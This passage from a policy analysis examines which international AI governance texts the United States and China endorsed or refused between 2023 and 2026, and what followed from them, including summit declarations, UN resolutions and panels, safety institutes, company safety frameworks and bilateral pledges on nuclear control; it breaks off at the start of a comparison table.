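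By September 2025 the Trump administration was objecting to international governance of AI in general, not just to one summit statement. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The US government's *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered the next month to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, calls UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and adds that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

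The policy is based on the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the plan supports work with like-minded nations but states that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It also describes international bodies as places where China gains influence. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios wanted to shrink the role of such bodies rather than compete for leadership inside them. The paper suggests that China sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and win friends, so an American refusal may help China do both.

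Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI, which nobody at the UN had set up. The Assembly had just created an advisory panel and a dialogue, both far weaker. Rejecting centralised control had little downside for the United States and probably pleased people at home. He grouped fear of existential risk with social equity and climate "catastrophism", two favourite targets of American conservatives. *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy. One admiring article is weak evidence of a large audience, but his choice of targets also suggests that he had Americans in mind.

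### Three military summits

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second took place in Seoul in September 2024, four months after the civilian summit there.

Press reports disagree about which texts China endorsed. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn, implies that China endorsed neither of the first two. But an earlier Reuters story, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee, 2024), reported that China endorsed the first. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, also says that China endorsed it. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* includes every permanent member of the Security Council except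 Russia among the 57 states that agreed to it.

| Summit | Text | United States | China | Endorsing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Yes | Yes | About 60 |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Yes | No | About 60 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | No | No | 35 at first, later 45 |

The Hague text is therefore an agreement that both powers endorsed, nine months before Bletchley. It was easy to accept. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) summarised it as underlining the need to put responsible use of military AI "higher on the political agenda" and to promote initiatives that help. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that, at the same summit, the United States presented its own framework while China recommended working through the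 UN.

The 2024 text was more specific. It covered what risk assessments governments should make, how to keep AI from helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked about the summit the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning cited Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and said that China had sent a delegation and would remain "open and constructive", but gave no reason for refusing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024).

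Outsiders have suggested several explanations for China's choices. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any agreement it didn't help to design. But China hadn't organised the Hague or Bletchley summits either, and it endorsed both texts. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* mentions a suspicion that China wants to bring AI into its armed forces as fast as possible and fears being held back, especially since American restrictions already limit its supply of chips. This explanation fits better because it shows why China would accept a vague text and refuse a more detailed one.

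The passage on nuclear weapons probably wasn't the main obstacle, since Xi accepted the same principle in Lima two months later. China may have preferred to make that promise directly to the United States rather than at a summit run by American partners. The United States has been selective too. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a General Assembly resolution in 2025 about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Both powers therefore withheld support from a UN text closely related to the principle of human control they had already accepted in a bilateral pledge.

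The text from A Coruña, Spain, contained twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. But RSIS notes that the text left out human control over nuclear weapons, and it still attracted fewer countries than the 2024 text. Delegates told Reuters that worsening relations between the United States and Europe, partly over Greenland, also made some governments hesitant. Neither explanation comes from an American official. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Britain, France and Pakistan as endorsers, so having nuclear weapons didn't rule out endorsing the text.

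Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*. Jin thinks the United States declined because it wants to protect its lead in military AI, while China objected to vague principles that did nothing to offset that lead. Jin's account is better evidence of how China wants the refusals to be seen than of what caused them, since China endorsed the much vaguer New Delhi Declaration sixteen days later.

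### Why London invited Beijing, and why Beijing came

Britain had considered hosting an international AI summit for several years before Bletchley. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee proposed in a 2018 report that Britain bring countries together to discuss the ethical use of AI, starting with a summit in London by the end of 2019. Britain has less influence over AI companies than the United States, a smaller market than the European Union and a smaller economy than China, so hosting was one of the few ways it could lead. A summit on global risks would have looked much less international without China.

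Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made a similar argument in public, saying that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. Some in his party disagreed, including his predecessor, Liz Truss, who urged him to withdraw China's invitation.

Sunak's government tried to satisfy both sides. It included China on the first day and in the declaration, but The Japan Times (2023) reported that on the second day Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, and that China didn't appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The Chinese science ministry then announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's ministerial meeting after all. Britain wanted China to endorse the declaration but didn't want to show it alongside British allies, while China wanted its attendance to be known.

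China's other motives are mostly inferred. Wu told the Bletchley summit that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI. He was probably addressing developing countries, many of which were not represented there.

Endorsing the declaration was easier for the United States because it called for nothing beyond President Biden's new executive order. The summit also gave his administration a chance to announce an American AI safety institute and support a close ally.

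### Competing for developing countries at the UN

There is little public evidence of why the two powers co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions in 2024. American diplomats spent months seeking China's support, which suggests they thought the Assembly would take their text more seriously if China backed it.

Both resolutions were probably aimed at developing countries. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has over 130 members, enough to win any vote in the Assembly. Both texts promised these countries help with AI, so a power that did not co-sponsor its rival's text would have seemed to oppose the help as well as the rival. The United States co-sponsored the Chinese text at the last minute, which could mean that it was reluctant, was waiting for the final wording, or was returning China's support for the American text.

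China's later actions are better evidence of its aims. In September 2024, China and Zambia held a meeting on AI capacity-building in New York. High-level representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to Geopolitechs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 26, 2024* (2024) describes the action plan China announced there. China clearly wanted developing countries to associate it with access to AI, though this doesn't show why it had supported the American resolution in March.

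### Why the Trump administration endorsed New Delhi

Kratsios, who led the American delegation to New Delhi, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House transcript). He also advised other countries against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The summit released its declaration the next day, with the United States among the endorsers. Kratsios presumably didn't think the declaration sacrificed national self-determination, so by his own classification it would be purely symbolic.

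The wording had become much easier for the administration to accept. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs doesn't contain "inclusive" or "sustainable", two words the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris, and it doesn't mention regulation. It calls for "energy efficient" systems rather than for making AI sustainable for the planet. It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and MeriTalk, which covers American government technology, noted that this passage matches the administration's positions. The declaration also promises to respect national sovereignty, as the American delegate had demanded at the UN four months earlier. China emphasises sovereignty in its own proposals too, so the phrase suited both powers.

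India may have chosen this language to win over the United States, but nothing public proves it. Its technology minister said he was delaying the declaration by a day to "maximise the number" of signatories, though more than 70 had already signed up, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. The wording had barely changed from the earlier draft, so India probably used the extra day to collect names rather than make concessions.

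The Trump administration also wanted to sell American AI abroad. Kratsios announced new programmes to finance exports to developing countries and to send volunteers to help them use the technology. On the day of his speech, the United States and India issued their own declaration, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Dawn reported. Nolan noted that India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. Refusing the host's main text that week would have been awkward, because India was a new partner and a huge market.

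The clearest difference between the Paris statement, which the United States did not endorse, and the New Delhi statement, which it did, is the wording. The partnership with India and the interests of industry probably helped in New Delhi, but India had also co-hosted the Paris summit, and American companies were present at both. Crenshaw (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the New Delhi trip as the second year in a row that the Chamber led a business delegation.

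Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was harsher, telling AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The phrase about industry-led measures supports her view. But Russia and Iran, which have little reason to please American companies, endorsed the same text.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that the United States might be open to voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules. The administration's later position partly supports this. Nextgov reported that in June 2026 a State Department official still opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms".

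Endorsing the declaration took even less diplomatic effort from China, because a text about sharing AI with developing countries suited the image it had been building at the UN. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) said that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent".

### Costly words, popular refusals or new governments

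Changes of government explain only part of the American record. Under Biden, the United States endorsed both 2024 resolutions, every summit declaration and the first two military texts. It first refused a summit statement 22 days after Trump returned to office, but his administration later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Changes of government explain even less of China's record, since China has accepted some texts and refused others with Xi in power throughout.

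The idea that governments refuse texts to please an audience also fits the United States better than China. Vance and Kratsios announced their objections in speeches before the world's press. China never publicized its refusals in Seoul, and after the military summit there, its spokesperson described China's role as constructive. Since China kept quiet about refusing, it probably objected to the texts themselves or to the forums that produced them.

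In the United States, the political effect of a text's wording depended on the audience. In 2019 the first Trump administration endorsed the G20 AI Principles, whose opening principle is headed "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", and the wording apparently did no harm. By 2025 both "inclusive" and "sustainable" had become partisan in the United States, which made a statement with those words in its title much harder for a Republican administration to endorse, even though they had no legal effect in either year.

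The best evidence that content matters comes from February 2026, when both powers did not endorse the A Coruña text but endorsed the New Delhi one within about two weeks, with no election in between. The A Coruña text was about weapons, was more concrete and came from a host with less to offer commercially, so it's impossible to say how much each difference mattered. But both governments were clearly choosing between texts rather than endorsing or refusing everything.

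This selectiveness makes an endorsement a little more informative, because it shows that the government had no strong objection to the text. It also makes the texts endorsed by both powers a biased sample, since each had to be mild enough for both. The military summits are a discouraging example for anyone who hopes to start with a mild text and make it firmer. Both powers endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the more specific second one, and neither endorsed the third. The United States may have stopped endorsing the texts more because its president changed than because of what the third one said, but China stopped under the same leadership.

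## What followed from the summits and UN resolutions

Between the Bletchley summit and late 2026, governments set up AI safety institutes, scientists wrote two large international reports, companies published safety plans, and the United Nations opened a regular forum on AI. But governments were worried about AI anyway and might have done much of this without the summits.

A later step counts here as a consequence of a text only if its founders named the text, or the meeting that produced it, as their mandate, if participants credit the text, or if the step is hard to explain otherwise. The third test gives much stronger evidence than the first two, but few steps meet it. The first two are weaker because diplomats cite earlier resolutions out of habit and summit organisers tend to believe their summit mattered. Whether both countries endorsed the text also matters, because China never endorsed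 some of the summit documents that led to the most follow-up.

### A scientific report with one superpower missing

The clearest result of Bletchley is the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) traces its mandate to the world leaders at Bletchley. That mandate came from the meeting itself. The declaration resolved to support a network of scientific research but didn't mention a report.

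Each country that Britain invited to Bletchley can nominate one member of the report's advisory panel, as can the UN, the European Union and the OECD. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice listed China's nominee as Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the American nominee as Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The second edition lists the same countries except the United States. An interim update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still counted 30 countries that November, so the United States may have left only in the few months before the second edition. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new edition after backing the first.

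Taking part commits a government to very little. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. Besides China's nominee, two scientists from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers. But the eighteen companies that reviewed the second edition include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and no Chinese developer.

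The report exists largely because of British policy. Britain owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute supplies much of the staff. But British policy doesn't explain why China keeps a nominee on a panel that Britain organises. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* suggests a motive: China often calls for the UN to lead on AI, but in practice it has preferred to keep a seat in Western-led efforts too. The summit gave China that seat, so the report passes the strictest of the three tests, at least for China.

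Some of the same people have kept working together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, all of whom also worked on the safety report. The committee also includes Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. These contacts could matter if the two governments ever want technical advice that both trust. However, American and Chinese scientists already collaborated a great deal before Bletchley, so not all of this cooperation resulted from the summit.

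It is harder to show that the report has changed policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) summarises a private discussion held in July 2026 among anonymous participants. Some said that the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law. The best-known Chinese document on the subject, the AI Safety Governance Framework, supports this claim only weakly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the framework as sorting risks into inherent, application-based and societal ones. These categories are similar but not the same, and the framework is guidance rather than law. It also first appeared in September 2024, after an interim version of the report but before the first full edition. The participants may have had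 other rules in mind.

### Safety institutes and a network without China

In the same month as the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models but has no power to regulate them. Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) conclude in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three.

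The British institute would probably exist even without the summit. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, seven months before the summit, and Ritchie and colleagues describe both the institute and the summit as responses to the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release. The summit better explains why other countries copied the British model. Araujo and colleagues think this may be the first type of AI institution that several governments adopted in a similar form. Governments reacting separately to ChatGPT would probably have created more varied bodies.

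In November 2024 the institutes formed a network. Its founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten members, including the United States but not China. The members said they were building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit, but that statement came out of the leaders' session, which China did not attend. The network is therefore good evidence that summit texts can lead to institutions, but not that texts endorsed by both powers do.

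China responded by creating a counterpart to the safety institutes. In February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the association describes itself as China's equivalent of those institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it as a way for China to claim a place among bodies that had initially left it out.

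The choice of Paris for the launch is hard to explain unless the founders had a foreign audience in mind. The English name also suggests this, because it puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name printed by DigiChina reverses the order and describes the body as a research network.

CnAISDA is more plausibly a reaction to the foreign institutes, and to China's exclusion from their network, than a result of the Bletchley Declaration. There is no sign that the network has since admitted China. CnAISDA's influence within China is uncertain. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for Chinese policy on advanced AI but say it faces substantial domestic challenges. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* similarly describes a group of leading experts who may struggle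 to turn ambition into influence.

Meanwhile, the original institutes stopped using the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and later that year the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Chinese body still has "safety" in its English name. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the new name as reflecting the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

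The technical work has continued despite the change. The network has since met in Seoul and published guidance on testing models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It might have signed these anyway, because the current administration treats such testing as a matter of national security. But it could start quickly because the previous administration had already set up an institute and announced it at a summit that both the United States and China attended.

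### Twenty companies and a promised document

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the May 2024 Seoul summit, are the easiest of the summit promises to check because each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework was to set out how the company would test its models, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases.

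Twenty companies signed, including Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai from China. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, never published the promised framework. The other twelve had published theirs by December 2025, nineteen months after the summit.

The 60% compliance rate for the Seoul commitments looks respectable for a voluntary promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023, using 30 yes-or-no questions and evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17%. These scores may be too low, since a company that kept a promise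 without publishing any evidence would get no credit. The Seoul figure may be too high, because companies got full credit for publishing a framework, however weak.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul pledge, after working on it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The summit turned an existing industry idea into a shared promise with a deadline, and the deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the first half of February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. Three competitors are unlikely to have finished at the same time by coincidence, so this is probably the best evidence in the record that a summit text changed what someone did.

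It is evidence about companies, though, and about mostly American ones. The Chinese government wasn't a party to the pledge.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when that becomes expensive. In February 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. That commitment resembled the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge. Anthropic argued that one company could not solve a problem that required all of them to act. This fits the argument by Downs and his co-authors that promises become harder to keep as they demand more, particularly when nobody punishes a breach.

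### From company promises to American law

The framework requirement has since become law in part of the United States. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California.

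This is hardening in the sense defined earlier. Within about sixteen months, a voluntary promise became a legal duty with penalties, and its wording became more precise. Zhang and colleagues say that the company frameworks informed both states' laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion also traced parts of SB 53 to the *International AI Safety Report* and to a study that California had commissioned.

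But California was already moving in this direction in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, when a state senator introduced a bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September, and SB 53 is its milder successor. Domestic politics is therefore enough to explain why California wanted such a law. The Seoul pledge probably made the second attempt easier, because many of the affected companies had already written the documents that the state was about to require, so opponents could hardly argue that the task was impossible.

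The federal government has taken a different approach, one that can be explained without the summits. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, and Tanner and colleagues describe the policy as voluntary, security-focused and adoption-first.

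### Company pledges and emergency plans in China

None of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul kept the promise to publish, but a larger group signed a similar pledge at home. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Five more companies joined in July 2025, when CnAISDA held a session in Shanghai to update the text. The new version added a promise to strengthen assessments of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

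The pledge came seven months after the Seoul pledge and covers some of the same ground, so its drafters had probably read the earlier one. The later pledge is weaker in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't disclosed the results.

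The Chinese document most like a Seoul framework came from an organisation that hadn't signed the Seoul pledge. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a non-profit, and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. Foreign practice clearly influenced the choice of tests. For biological risks, for example, the framework recommends some of the question sets that Western researchers use. But laboratories can learn of such tests from published papers, so their use here doesn't show that the diplomatic agreements had an effect.

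Chinese officials have also begun to treat AI as a possible source of disasters. A national emergency plan published in February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the things authorities should monitor. Two months later, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should have systems for early warning and emergency response.

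These steps extend an emergency system that China has been building since the early 2000s. Zhang and colleagues describe other countries as "independently reaching similar conclusions". China has also responded to problems at home. When OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's computer, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it in state enterprises and government agencies. One official body warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails and data.

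The most direct Chinese acknowledgement of the multilateral texts is in the World Internet Conference's report of November 2025, which lists the General Assembly's resolutions among the world's efforts to govern AI and credits the United States with promoting the network of safety institutes. Its co-lead, Zeng Yi, was also China's nominee to the *International AI Safety Report*, so the Conference's report shows that well-connected Chinese experts follow these processes closely. But because it recommends a UN-centred system, it would be expected to cite UN resolutions anyway, and the citations are weak evidence of what shaped Chinese rules.

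### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The UN has the longest written record of follow-up. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution's opening paragraphs recall six earlier resolutions, including the American-led and Chinese-led ones of 2024.

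The two 2024 resolutions may still have contributed little. The Assembly had already decided to create both bodies when it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on technology, in September 2024. The idea came from a group of experts whom Secretary-General Guterres had appointed in October 2023, before either country had proposed its resolution. The UN's page on the Dialogue, UN (2026), traces the Dialogue to the Compact, the wider pact that contains it, and the resolution that set the terms. The American and Chinese texts may have helped by making AI a normal subject for the Assembly, but the secretariat would probably have pressed for a panel anyway.

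The United States let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote. The UN's account of the meeting shows that on the same day the American delegation demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only one to vote against it. Its choice not to oppose the AI resolution is slightly more informative given that it was willing to oppose a minor text alone.

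Six months later, the United States changed its position. It demanded a recorded vote on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members. The UN recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

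The vote didn't stop the members from taking up their three-year terms the same day. But it shows that the 2025 resolution doesn't belong on a list of texts that both powers endorsed, since the United States at most tolerated the resolution and later opposed it openly. Nine days after the vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which created no new body.

### What the panel and the Geneva meeting produced

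The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards can't keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The *International AI Safety Report* had made much the same point five months earlier. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the Bletchley process probably influenced the UN one through him.

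Tanner and colleagues report the panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which both powers might find awkward. The panel's report, like the Bletchley report, makes no policy recommendations. The panel's chairs argued that recommendations would make the evidence political. Omitting them helps to protect the panel's reputation, but it also lets every government welcome the report without having to respond to it.

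The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Despite having voted against the panel, the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

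The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, which doesn't commit any government. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development if governments weigh its risks.
- Poorer countries lack the infrastructure and skills to benefit.
- Human rights, especially children's, need protection.
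- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone had disagreed with these statements in 2023, but priorities differed in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A forum in which governments set the agenda will probably spend more time on access to AI than on its dangers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accordingly treats Geneva mainly as a meeting about the gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else.

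Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several participants were fairly positive about Geneva. They valued the panel's report because it moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talks abstract. The panel and the Dialogue are products of the UN process, since domestic politics in the United States or China doesn't explain why they exist. It is much less clear that they have changed anything in either country. There is no sign so far that either government has accepted a finding it would have preferred to ignore.

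The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page announces the next Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. This meeting has a somewhat harder task, because the 2025 resolution instructs its chairs to hold talks among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Such understandings would be more than a summary but still far from a rule. The Assembly may decide during its session beginning in September 2027 whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

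### Investment summits and rival clubs

Other developments since Bletchley have gone against the hopes of 2023. The summits moved from safety towards investment and development, as their official names suggest. The 2023 meeting was the "AI Safety Summit", while Paris hosted the "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit". AI Safety in China judged that the Paris summit had failed to produce concrete safety measures like those agreed at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States and China have also continued to dispute access to advanced chips and Chinese companies' copying of American models, and no joint text has restrained either country.

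Each country has also begun to build its own international group. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The chair's statement from the conference there also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply chains, had grown to 24 signatories by then.

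These clubs look more like Drezner's rival standards than anything in the earlier declarations, but neither has much substance yet. Tanner and colleagues' participants described the Chinese organisation as largely for show, with no Western members and few African ones. Several also questioned what Pax Silica offered without a public plan. Some worried that the two clubs together would encourage other countries to think in terms of two camps.

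The same participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. One example they gave was how to respond when something goes wrong with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

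## The US-China pledges on human control and incident warnings

Since 2024 the United States and China have also worked on specific problems directly with each other, through a series of talks and short pledges. If non-binding texts build on one another, the pattern should be easiest to see here, because the same two governments take part each time and the subjects are narrow. If these pledges don't build on one another, that would count against the building-block argument more than a weak summit declaration does. But presidents who meet usually want something to announce, so these pledges may be partly for show too.

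### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. On 14 May 2024, White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry in Geneva for a day of talks, which both governments afterwards called constructive. In their readouts, the Americans also reported raising concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither government announced a date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

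Biden and Xi made a more definite pledge at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts, the leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Press reports before the California meeting had predicted a pledge on AI in drones and nuclear command. The nuclear pledge came a year after that meeting and did not include drones.

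The pledge probably changed little in either country's plans. The United States had already promised in a 2022 policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. China had not publicly made the same promise, so its public position changed more. But Xi has spent years tightening his personal control of the armed forces, and he is unlikely to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

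The Lima pledge also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret radar signals, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to overrule it. A pledge about those earlier steps would be much more demanding. The two governments had no regular forum for negotiating one, because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

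### From a "protocol" to a dialogue

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety and could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Its statement, as Xinhua reported it, didn't mention a protocol.

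Bessent's explanation makes the talks sound fragile, because it implies that the United States would have less reason to talk if China caught up. He may have given it mainly to reassure Americans who see any talks with China as a concession.

The same visit produced another phrase that both governments could use, "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to “Strategic Stability” in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" because the two governments define the phrase differently.

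The first session of the new AI talks took place in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American side. China Daily's report on the day's talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

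The new talks therefore started over with different people instead of continuing from Geneva. He and Bessent far outrank the officials who met in 2024 and can take a proposal straight to their presidents. But both oversee economic policy, and neither commands armed forces. Because AI is part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

Xi's visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews quoted the AI passages from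 both.

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
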